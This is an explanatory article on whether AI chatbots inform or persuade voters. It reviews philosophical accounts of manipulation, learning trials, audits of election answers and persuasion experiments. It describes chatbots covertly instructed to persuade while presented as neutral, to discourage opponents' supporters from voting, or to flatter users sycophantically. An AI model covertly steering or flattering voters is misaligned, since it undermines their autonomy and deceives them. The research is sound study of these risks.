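# Can AI chatbots persuade voters as well as inform them?

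## What separates informing a voter from persuading one?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce replies. Whoever runs a chatbot can give the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user usually never sees. A company might use one to keep replies short, while a campaign might use one to make the model argue for a candidate. A chatbot instructed to take a political side is an *instructed persuader*, and one without such an instruction is a *default chatbot*.

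Voters can ask the same questions of a chatbot meant to inform them and one meant to persuade them, such as where to vote, what a tax proposal would do, or which candidate suits them. The answers may teach them something, change their minds, or do both. Ancient critics of democracy worried about speakers who won citizens over without making them any wiser. With chatbots the worry is more practical, because one model can do both jobs and a few lines of text can switch it from teaching to campaigning.

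### Knowledge, attitudes and behaviour

Researchers who study political messages measure three outcomes. Political knowledge is belief in true political claims and disbelief in false ones, and researchers test it with quiz-like questions. An attitude is how much a person supports a policy or candidate, usually recorded as a number on a scale. Behaviour is what the person does, such as voting or signing a petition. Because ballots are secret, researchers often measure how people say they intend to vote, which is closer to an attitude.

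Conversations with chatbots that teach people more also seem to change their attitudes more, but getting people to act appears to be a separate effect. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to talk UK adults into signing real petitions. The first study compared 15 versions of the experiment (five models, three kinds of conversation). In versions where participants said they had learned more, support for the petition also rose more, with a correlation of 0.87 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). But neither learning nor the rise in support had a detectable relation to how many people signed. Attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Fifteen data points are few for a correlation, though a second study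 with eight persuasion strategies produced the same pattern.

### Four tests

Four obvious criteria could separate civic education from persuasion: the speaker's aim, the content of the message, how it works on the listener, and its effect. Each works in many cases, but none is reliable on its own.

One difference between informing and persuading is the aim. A teacher wants the class to understand a proposal, while a campaigner wants a yes vote. A chatbot's system prompt can state its aim explicitly without the user knowing. In the experiments behind *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants were told in a debriefing that the model had been instructed to persuade them of one answer rather than give a balanced view.

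But a message can be slanted when nobody meant it to be. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* points out that algorithms do not seem to have intentions. A default chatbot whose training happened to tilt its summaries would pass the aim test but could still change votes. Even with human speakers, it can be unclear whose aim counts. The philosopher Robert Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, notes that dozens of people may work on a single campaign advertisement, and they may judge its reasons differently. A speaker who wants to persuade can also inform, as a doctor does when she hopes you will give up smoking and tells you accurately what smoking does.

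One difference is whether the message is accurate, balanced and complete. Suppose a town is voting on Measure 4, a $30 million bond for a new fire station that would cost a typical homeowner $110 a year. A chatbot lists the cost, the overrun on the town's last building project, and the small number of fires last year. Every item is true, but the list misleads the voter because it leaves out that the present station stands on a flood plain and has flooded twice. Such omissions matter all the more because supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success for persuasive chatbots in the research reviewed in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

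Adding more facts does not always stop a speaker from influencing how people interpret them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the case of a surgeon who can describe an operation as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent fatality rate. Both descriptions state the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients respond to them differently, and a surgeon who gives both must still put one first. The entry also discusses the political theorist Andrew Sabl, who describes insiders misleading people by releasing huge amounts of information and then offering a biased frame for making sense of it.

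In the Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how each influences the listener. In their account, rational persuasion has transparent goals, supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, while manipulation circumvents or weakens the listener's capacity to reason.

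The process test draws an important distinction, but it differs from the one between informing and persuading. An honest, openly partisan canvasser with good arguments passes the test while still trying to persuade. The test is also hard to apply to emotional appeals. A graphic warning about smoking may give a smoker no new information, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not regard such warnings as obviously manipulative. Deciding which emotional appeals bypass judgement requires a prior view about which emotions fit the situation.

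The process can also vary while the aim stays fixed. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a covert goal in two sets of conversations. In one set, they told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they left those instructions out and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Even the second set fell short of rational persuasion by the paper's definition, because the goal was still covert.

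A message can change people's attitudes or votes by informing them, so such a change doesn't by itself show that the message persuaded rather than informed. In 2010, a panel of about two dozen Oregon voters, a cross-section of the state, spent five days studying Measure 73, which would raise minimum sentences for certain repeat sex crimes and require jail for repeat drunk driving. The panel then wrote a statement for the official pamphlet that goes to every registered voter. John Gastil, a political scientist who studied the process, reports that reading the statement doubled the number of voters at least leaning against the measure, though it still passed. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* found that reading the statement also changed people's knowledge of the issue and how they traded off the values at stake.

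If we judge only by effect, the state of Oregon ran a "no" campaign. The example is imperfect, because the panel had sided 21 to 3 against the measure and wrote a scathing critique. Still, the readers did learn something, and Gastil et al. (2023) later found again that reading such a guide raised voters' policy knowledge. Deliberative polls, which survey a representative group before and after it studies and discusses balanced material, also shift opinions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) therefore uses them as a standard for judging a chatbot's influence.

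The effect test also errs in the other direction, because it doesn't count a chatbot as persuading when it is instructed to persuade but fails. In the field experiment behind *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot had covert instructions to persuade but mostly failed.

The tests are more useful when applied to different questions. Information differs from advocacy mainly in aim and content, while fair advocacy differs from manipulation in process. Effect is a measure of how much any of it mattered, which is a separate question from whether anyone did wrong.

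### Manipulation and open argument

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, and manipulation is the objectionable kind. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but two proposals are especially relevant to chatbots.

Noggle defines manipulation as "the attempt to get someone to adopt any faulty mental state". Faulty mental states include false beliefs, irrational desires and fears out of proportion to the danger. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, instead emphasize concealment. They define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides.

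The "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and a voiceover insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a textbook case of manipulation, yet its purpose was plain to anyone watching. Manipulation therefore doesn't always depend on concealment, and an account based on inappropriate fear explains this case better. Under the covert-influence account, a chatbot that secretly works for one side is objectionable even if it tells a voter only true things. Noggle's definition counts it as manipulative only if the selection of facts is meant to leave the voter with a distorted picture.

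Noggle's account is also difficult to apply to software because, as Werner (2024) classes it in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, it starts from what the influencer intends, and a model may intend nothing. One solution is to look at the intentions of the people who wrote the system prompt. Another comes from the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who describes an "objective" kind of manipulation in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*. A person or group sets in motion a process that takes advantage of flaws in people's reasoning, and intends or at least welcomes the result. The process can be impersonal and can fail on most of its targets, as long as it works on enough of them and they are not to blame for falling for it. This seems to fit a chatbot with a million users better than a model of manipulation with one manipulator and one victim.

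For practical purposes, manipulation is influence that works through a flaw in the listener's reasoning (a false belief, a misplaced emotion, or not knowing that someone is trying to influence them) and could not have worked through reasons the listener could examine. In open argument, the listener can see which side the speaker is on and what the speaker's reasons are.

Some theorists ask for more than openness. Keith Dowding, in Noggle's summary, wants persuaders to offer only reasons they accept themselves and to remain willing to change their own minds. A chatbot instructed to persuade can hardly meet this standard, since it will argue either side depending on the prompt. But much human campaigning would fail too. Nathaniel Klemp's category of "strategic persuasion" covers such campaigning, which he treats as less desirable than a sincere exchange of reasons but still a legitimate part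 of politics.

Democratic theory gives good reason to tolerate persuasion and even to welcome it. A democratic government claims authority from the consent of its citizens, and that consent means more if they have had the chance to hear the case against their first opinion. Noggle argues that rational persuasion preserves a person's autonomy and may enhance it, because it helps people match their choices to the facts and to their own deeper values. Manipulation breaks the link between people's choices and those facts and values. If governing elites practise it, they shape the opinions citizens are supposed to use to hold them to account.

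Christiano adds a condition specific to politics, where activists and voters nearly always share some interests and differ on others. In Christiano's view, persuasion is fully legitimate when the speaker acknowledges both the shared and the conflicting interests, and becomes manipulative when the speaker doesn't mention the possible conflict. Assef Sharon, another theorist in Noggle's survey, doesn't trust discussion to separate good influence from bad, and warns that public debate creates its own opportunities for manipulation.

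### One ballot measure, four chatbots

In the earlier example of Measure 4 and the fire station, suppose a voter asks a chatbot for help with the measure. Four possible replies are assessed below.

| Reply | Aim | Content | Process | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the date, polling place and rules | Help the voter cast a ballot | Right or wrong, with no sides to balance | No argument to assess | May raise turnout; unlikely to change attitudes |
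| Explains both sides | Understanding | Accurate, with equal care for each side | Reasons for and against | More knowledge; the vote may change either way |
| Advocates a yes vote | A yes vote | Possibly all true, but one-sided | Open argument if the voter knows the aim | More support, if it works |
| Recommends a vote from the voter's stated values | A vote that suits the voter | A verdict, only as good as the match | Depends on whether the voter can check the reasoning | The vote may change with little learning |

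Telling people when and where to vote is mostly safe. A wrong date can still keep someone from voting, though, and giving false directions to a rival's supporters is an old dirty trick. Accurate details can also serve a partisan aim, for example if the operator sends reminders only to the streets where people are most likely to vote yes.

The chatbot that explains both sides must be even-handed, which means treating opposing views with equal depth, accuracy and willingness to help. It does not have to make both cases equally strong. If the flood records clearly favour one side, a reply that makes the two look evenly matched is inaccurate. A voter who switches from no to yes after reading a fair explanation has not been wronged.

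Whether a chatbot that advocates for one side is campaigning openly or influencing voters covertly depends a lot on how it is labeled. True statements from a chatbot on the "Yes on 4" website are ordinary campaigning, but the same statements are covert influence when they come from an assistant that the voter takes to be neutral. Fact-checking can't distinguish the two cases because the words are identical and true in both.

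The recommendation is the hardest of the four to place because the voter asked for it and it seems meant to help, but someone has to decide which values to ask about. A chatbot that begins with property taxes will tend towards recommending a no vote, while one that begins with emergency response times will tend towards yes. If the voter cares about both, the chatbot must also decide how much each should count, which is a large part of what a vote expresses. If the chatbot explains its reasoning, including what would reverse its answer, the reply is close to the two-sided explanation. If it only says "vote yes", the voter gets a decision but learns almost nothing about the measure.

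### How to read the experiments

Researchers need a randomised experiment to fill in the last column of that table, because reading transcripts is not enough. They randomly assign people either to have the conversation under study or to a control group that does not. The two groups therefore start out alike on average, and a later gap between them reflects the conversation plus some luck. The persuasive effect is the size of that gap in attitude or behaviour. Researchers usually report it with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck. If the range includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

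Asking people the same question before and after a chat is a weaker method than using a control group, since answers drift and chatting itself might change them. Hewitt and colleagues had their control group talk to the same models about travel. Half of their twelve topics concerned chatbots themselves, so just using one could have changed people's views.

Effects on yes-or-no outcomes are given in percentage points. If 20% of the control group and 40% of the other group sign a petition, the effect is 20 percentage points, even though the signing rate has doubled. In their second study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 19.7 percentage points on petition signing.

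Attitudes need a different unit, because one study may use a 7-point scale and another a 100-point scale. The usual solution is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary:

effect in SDs = (average of the chat group − average of the control group) ÷ SD

On a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25, a gap of 5 points is 0.2 SD. Support for the petitions in the second study rose by 0.15 SD, which would be a little under 4 points on such a scale.

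A study's setting matters as much as its arithmetic. Most of this research consists of survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to chat with a chatbot inside a questionnaire, which guarantees their attention. A field experiment takes place in everyday life or something close to it, where people can ignore the chatbot or talk to it about something else. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the engagement they paid for may be difficult to get at scale.

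Points on an attitude scale are also a different unit from percentage points of the vote. Vargiu and Nai describe chatbots that raised support for a candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, and the same article puts the effect of political advertising on vote choices at under one percentage point. If every voter's support for a candidate rose by 3 points, someone who started at 20 would end at 23 and still vote for the opponent. Only people near the middle would switch, so the number of votes gained would depend on how many of them there are.

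## Do voters learn from talking to chatbots?

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports how people used its chatbot, Claude. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, and did not ask Claude to choose for them.

Researchers have used two methods to study whether voters become better informed by talking to chatbots. In learning experiments, they test what people believe before and after using a chatbot. In audits, they put voters' questions to chatbots and check the answers. Results from the experiments are mostly reassuring, unlike those from the audits, partly because the two methods deal with different kinds of facts.

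### How many voters ask

Some of the best evidence on use and learning comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible voters, conducted in the four days after the UK general election of 4 July 2024. Among those who had used a chatbot in the previous four weeks, 32% had asked one about current affairs or political issues, about the same share as had used one for work or education.

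The same paper gives a figure of 13% for all eligible voters, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* rounds to one in eight. The 13% comes from multiplying the 32% by the share of the sample who used chatbots, about 41%.

This estimate is probably high. When the survey asked everyone which sources they had used to find out about politics, only 9% picked chatbots, against 54% for television and 29% for internet search. The question behind the 32% also covered any UK political issue or current affairs, so someone who asked about a rail strike would count, but Luettgau and colleagues describe the answers as information relevant to people's electoral choice. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a similar number for a different question. In a US poll in May 2026, 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots.

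Of the British users who had asked chatbots about politics, 89% found the replies useful and 87% found them accurate. The 87% figure is weak evidence that the replies were accurate, since people who ask a question because they don't know the answer have trouble spotting a wrong one.

### Measuring what people learned

Luettgau and colleagues ran randomised trials with 2,858 UK residents to test whether people learn from chatbots. In the main trial, some of the 1,147 participants researched political topics with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) and the others used an internet search engine.

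Participants first rated how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each topic had eight true statements, such as that the UK's ten warmest years on record have all come since 2002, and eight false ones, such as that most migrants to the UK struggle to speak English. Each person then researched two of the topics, picked at random, and rated the statements on all four again.

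Since answers can drift between one test and the next, the analysis works by subtraction:

1. Take the average rating after the research minus the average rating before it, separately for true and false statements.
2. Subtract the change for false statements from the change for true ones. A person who just becomes more agreeable scores zero here, and only someone who gets better at telling true from false scores above zero.
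3. Do the same for the two topics the person did not research, and subtract that too. This removes whatever came from taking the test twice.
4. Compare what is left between the chatbot group and the search group.

The changes were small. On the topics they researched, chatbot users' agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points on the 7-point scale, and their agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. For search users, the figures were 0.08 and 0.10. Chatbots therefore seem to be ahead, with a combined change of 0.31 points against 0.18 for search. Nearly all of this lead disappears in the full statistical model, which also takes account of the topics people did not research. The model's results are in log-odds, a unit suited to ratings, rather than points. Researching a topic improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26 log-odds, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine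 added 0.02.

Chatbot users were also slightly quicker. They spent about 18 minutes on the two research tasks, against about 20 for search users.

Some of the marking is questionable. The list of true statements includes the claim that renewables already provide 50% of UK energy, which is about right for electricity but much too high once petrol and gas heating are included. Anyone who learned the difference would have lost marks. A mistake like this affects both groups, so it shouldn't favour either method, but it makes the measured learning smaller than the real learning.

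### No detectable difference is not equivalence

The paper's title claims that chatbots increase knowledge "as effectively as" search. The estimated difference is close to zero, at 0.02, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from −0.09 to 0.13. The width of that interval limits how strongly the result supports the claim.

Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance that any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 would be too small to matter. They then cite their interval "fully encloses" this band as support for finding no difference. This is backwards, because showing that two methods are equivalent requires the whole interval to fit inside the band, so that every plausible difference is negligible. Given a total learning effect of 0.26, the data are compatible with chatbots teaching people anywhere from about a third less than search to about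 half more.

The trial detected no difference between chatbots and search, but it did not prove that there is none. It does give good evidence against the more worrying possibility that chatbots leave people less informed than before, because even at the lower end of the interval, chatbot users would have learned something.

The comparison between chatbots and web search is also out of date. The chatbots in the trial could not search the web, but most chatbots now can. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results, so a voter who uses one may well be reading the output of a large language model.

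### Views moved as well

Participants also rated their agreement with progressive and conservative opinions on the four topics, for example on whether prisons should rehabilitate or punish. Researching a topic moved them 0.23 towards the progressive side, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.33. The shift was about the same for chatbots and search, although this comparison too had a wide margin of error.

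Search users' views moved as well as chatbot users', so the cause is more likely to be something the groups had in common than bias in the chatbots. The evidence on these topics may favour progressive positions, or most of what is written about them online may. Participants may also have looked for material that suited their existing views, since 32% of them supported Labour and 13% the Conservatives. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. As with the Oregon voters who read the citizens' panel's statement, the change alone does not show that anyone persuaded the participants.

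### Why a persuasive prompt made no difference

In a separate trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o different system prompts. One told it to persuade the user of a set of opinions. Another told it to be sycophantic by treating the user as an expert and saying what the user wanted to hear. Neither prompt measurably changed how much people learned compared with the default chatbot (estimated difference 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12).

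The persuasive prompt allowed only logical arguments and accurate information. A model that follows this instruction gives people true facts whichever side it argues for, so there is little reason to expect them to do worse on a test of true and false statements, even though chatbots told to persuade do shift attitudes in other experiments.

The trial was also poorly suited to detecting persuasion. For each topic, the researchers chose at random which side the model would argue for. If it moved one person to the left and another to the right, these shifts would cancel out in the average. To detect persuasion, the researchers would need to check whether each person moved towards the side the model argued for, but Luettgau and colleagues do not report that comparison.

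Opposing effects that cancel out could also explain the result for the sycophantic model, which received the user's answers to ten opinion questions and was told to respect them. This might strengthen a true belief in one person and a false one in another, leaving the average unchanged. The trial does suggest that a model can take sides without making people less informed, provided it sticks to the facts.

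### What conversation adds

Two experiments with nationally representative American samples had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly gave people ChatGPT, Google Search or no help, and tested what they learned about US crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and felt confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantively from Google users in either respect. They did understand the material better than Google users. This is what one might expect if a chatbot's main advantage is explaining information rather than finding more of it.

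*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, by Jaidka and Furniturewala, comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation. Participants in the United States and India answered quiz questions about a party's record on an issue. Some received a list of news articles that ChatGPT had found, while others discussed articles from either ChatGPT's selection or Google News with a chatbot. People given ChatGPT's list learned only 0.05 SD more than the study's baseline group, well within the margin of error. Those who talked to a chatbot learned 0.41 SD more than the baseline group with ChatGPT's articles and 0.33 SD more with Google's. The conversation seems to have mattered much more than the source of the articles.

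These gains are large, but the chatbot had an unfair advantage. Its instructions included the questions from the quiz that participants had taken at the start, and it was instructed to guide them towards better answers without giving the answers away. People in the chatbot groups also spent much longer on the task. Some questions tested what the articles had reported more than settled fact. For example, one asked which topic was "predicted to be a significant factor" for voters in 2024, and the correct answer was climate change.

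Women seem to have learned more than men from talking to chatbots in Jaidka and Furniturewala's study, although its title warns that chatbots can make gender gaps in political knowledge worse. Talking to the chatbot with Google's articles raised women's knowledge gains by 0.75 SD over the baseline, and men's by only 0.12. With ChatGPT's articles, the increases were 0.62 for women and 0.31 for men. In the baseline group, men had learned slightly more than women, although that difference could be chance. The study's figures measure how much people learned, not how much they knew to begin with, so the overall gap in knowledge could have widened or narrowed.

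People can also come away from a chat feeling better informed than they are. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 conversations about US and Indian politics that 152 people had with the same kind of tutoring chatbot. When more of the chatbot's text was explanation, users' confidence in their understanding rose more, but their knowledge gains were no larger. The gains were slightly smaller, though that could be chance.

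Furniturewala and colleagues argue that explanations produce learning only by getting people to think, which they measured by counting words in users' messages that signal reasoning or doubt. Their results only partly support this. When they traced the link from explanation to knowledge through this engagement, more explanation went with less learning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rich explanations help.

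The study's other main result is easier to interpret. Longer conversations went with more learning among people who felt able to understand politics, and among people whose messages showed more reflection. Among everyone else, length had little relation to learning. If this holds up, chatbots could teach the most to people who already feel able to understand politics. But people weren't randomly assigned to long or short conversations, so those who were learning more may have chosen to keep going.

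### Correcting false beliefs

Some people already believe something false when they come to a chatbot. The best-known test of whether a chatbot can change such beliefs used conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower by that much two months later. A professional fact-checker rated more than 99% of a sample of the model's claims true.

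These chatbots were instructed to persuade, yet they made people's beliefs more accurate. The conversations look a lot like teaching, both in their content and in their effect on people's knowledge. Rand told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that models persuade because they come up with "facts or factual claims" and are "just good clear explainers".

The conspiracy experiment made people's beliefs more accurate because the researchers had the model argue against beliefs that were nearly all false. A model told to argue against a true belief might also succeed.

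Default chatbots also dispute false claims when users bring them up. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) is an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. It tested six chatbots with leading questions about election controversies, such as how many noncitizens vote in Ohio without getting caught. According to *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* (Greenwood, 2026), the chatbots refuted the premise in 91% of English replies and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1% to 2%.

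This shows what the chatbots wrote, but not how a believer would have responded to it. Each question was also a single message, and someone who argues back for ten minutes might get a more accommodating answer.

### Wrong dates and missed deadlines

Chatbots seem to handle well-known false claims better than questions about local voting procedures. Before the 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned an audit of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The questions were copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resembled what voters type. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact,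 and 5.9% of answers contained a mistake that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

The 13.9% figure applies only to questions about how to vote. Across all of the audit's more than 150,000 answers, which also covered candidates, policies and who was likely to win, 5.1% contained a clear factual error.

About one in three of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, as were one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A date that is too late is worse than one that is too early, because a voter who trusts it may miss the deadline.

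These results are hard to compare with the learning experiments. Luettgau and colleagues tested facts about national issues that thousands of articles discuss. Voting rules differ between states and sometimes between counties, and they change between elections, so a model that relies on its training may repeat outdated rules. Errors about voting can also do more harm. Someone who learns nine true facts about immigration and one false one is probably better informed overall, but a voter who has the wrong date can miss the election even if they know all the other rules.

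The audits had no comparison group, so they do not show how often the same voters would get wrong answers from an ordinary search, an old leaflet or a neighbour. The chatbots clearly did worse than a correct official website, but that is a demanding standard, and not everyone would have found the website.

Estimates of the error rate depend heavily on the questions and on what counts as an error. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that when the company Forum AI tested four chatbots on news topics, nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. De la Fuente and colleagues asked their six chatbots practical questions about voting in ten states in June and found that 12% of the English answers were outdated or inaccurate, which is closer to Gardner's figure. Another 16% were basically correct but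 left out something that could cause problems for a voter, such as a step without which officials might reject the ballot. The researchers had picked states with recent rule changes and lawsuits, so the national rate may be lower.

The answers were worse in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 71% of English answers accurate and complete, but only 55% of Spanish ones. Gardner found that 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Spanish speakers may also have fewer good alternatives, since only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish.

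Chatbots have probably improved since the previous US election cycle. Early in 2024, the journalist Julia Angwin and the Princeton professor Alondra Nelson tested five leading models on election questions and found half the responses inaccurate, according to Northeastern University's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election*. The questions and scoring were different, so the drop from 50% to around 13% doesn't measure progress. The States United Democracy Center, which has also tested chatbots, has found better factual accuracy but still finds incomplete answers that don't send voters to official sources.

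Some of the companies dispute the October findings. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises their replies to the US broadcaster NPR. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". That objection applies more to a separate NPR test, in which reporters pressed chatbots to name candidates, than to an audit that used ordinary search queries. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

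Anthropic objected more specifically that the auditors had put some questions to Claude through an API, a connection for software developers, where some of the consumer version's safeguards may not have been active. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar. De la Fuente and colleagues, who rated 64% of Claude's English answers accurate and complete, acknowledge the same weakness in their own audit. But they tested the consumer version of Meta's chatbot by hand, and it scored 61%, the lowest of the six chatbots.

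## How far can a chatbot told to persuade move opinions and votes?

In experiments, chatbots instructed to persuade shift people's opinions, though the size of the shift depends largely on the topic. A few minutes of conversation moved people by a point or two on a 100-point scale in a US presidential race, and by ten points or more on an unfamiliar ballot measure. Most of the change seems to fade within months.

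### Four contests

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots told to persuade voters about the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

In the US experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Each person picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to their choice and wrote a few lines about it. They then exchanged three rounds of messages over about eight minutes with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so many people talked to one that argued for the candidate they opposed.

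The model received each person's preference and written answers. The researchers told it to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to use compelling arguments. Its second goal was to make its candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the opponent's supporters less likely.

The researchers told the US participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained its real instructions in a debriefing. The US results therefore show the effect of advocacy from a chatbot that people had reason to think was neutral. However, Nature Asia reported in its press release about the research, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

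After the conversation, people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the pro-Harris one (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). The experiment had no neutral conversation for comparison, so this gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. A campaign that ran only one would get about half of it on average. The gap was about 4 points when the conversation was about policy and about 2 when it was about the candidates' personal qualities.

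The effect also depended on participants' prior preferences. The study's regression implies a gap of 3.7 points for someone one standard deviation closer to Trump than the average participant, and 2.1 points for someone one standard deviation closer to Harris. In all three national elections, the chatbots had more effect on people who opposed their candidate than on people who already supported them. Many supporters were already near the end of the scale and had little room to move.

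Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election happened that day. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after the pro-Harris chatbot than after the pro-Trump one, and the share choosing Trump was 2.2 points higher after the pro-Trump chatbot. Each chatbot also made its own candidate's supporters about 2 points more likely to vote, on a 0–100 scale. Neither detectably discouraged the other side's supporters from voting.

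The Massachusetts experiment involved 501 people in the week before the same election. Among those without strong views, people who talked to a chatbot arguing for "yes" ended up 22.7 points more favourable to the measure than those who talked to one arguing for "no". Compared with a control group that had a different conversation, the "yes" chatbot moved strong opponents by 14.8 points and the "no" chatbot moved strong supporters by 5.6. The figure for strong opponents is rough because it comes from only 99 people, and its interval runs from 6 to 24 points.

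In Canada and Poland, the gap between the opposing chatbots was about 10 points, more than three times the US figure. During the conversation, people moved about 5 points towards whichever candidate the chatbot supported. These figures are for the standard chatbot; a version told to avoid facts was much less persuasive. In Poland, a chatbot given no instructions on how to persuade was not detectably less persuasive than one given the researchers' detailed advice.

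| Contest | Participants | Gap between opposing chatbots (0–100 scale) | Difference in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1; Trump 2.2 |
| Massachusetts psychedelics measure, 2024 | 501 | 22.7 (people without strong views) | The scale itself recorded support for the measure |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4; Poilievre 9.8 |
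| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5; Nawrocki 6.3 |

In the referees' reports, which the journal published as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee doubted that a shift of 2 to 3 points would matter in a high-profile national election with many competing messages. Another pointed out that going from 100 to 98 would not affect someone's vote. The question about stated votes partly addresses this objection, since people had to name a choice.

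Vargiu and Nai, who were also referees, objected to the scale. A score of 50 could mean someone likes both candidates, dislikes both, or isn't interested in either. A move towards Harris might therefore mean that a person likes her more, or only that they like Trump less.

### Why the US presidential race moved least

Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so a few more facts made little difference. A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a person's opinion of a candidate is the average of everything they know about that candidate, with each item scored from 0 to 100:

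- Someone who knows 5 things averaging 40 hears 5 new things that score 80. Their opinion rises to 60.
- Someone who knows 95 things averaging 40 hears the same 5 new things. Their opinion rises to 42.

The same conversation moves the first person by 20 points and the second by 2. Real opinions aren't simple averages, but the US answers were unusually stable. A statistical model based mostly on people's answers before the conversation accounted for 94% of the variation in their answers afterwards, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland.

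Party loyalty probably also matters. A Trump supporter who switches to Harris has to abandon a side, while a voter can change their mind about psychedelics without doing so. One referee asked whether persuasion might work differently in countries with more than two main parties, where changing one's vote may be easier.

High stakes alone don't seem to protect people from persuasion, since Canadians and Poles were also choosing national leaders. But the four experiments used different participants and partly different models, so comparing them can't show why the US figure was lower. Lin and colleagues leave that question to future research and warn against generalising from US presidential politics.

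### Hundreds of policy issues

The largest set of experiments tested persuasion on policies instead of candidates. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

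On average, the chatbots moved people 9.4 points towards the position they argued for. People who disagreed with that position at the start moved 15.2 points on average. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points overall, and those who had disagreed 26.5 points.

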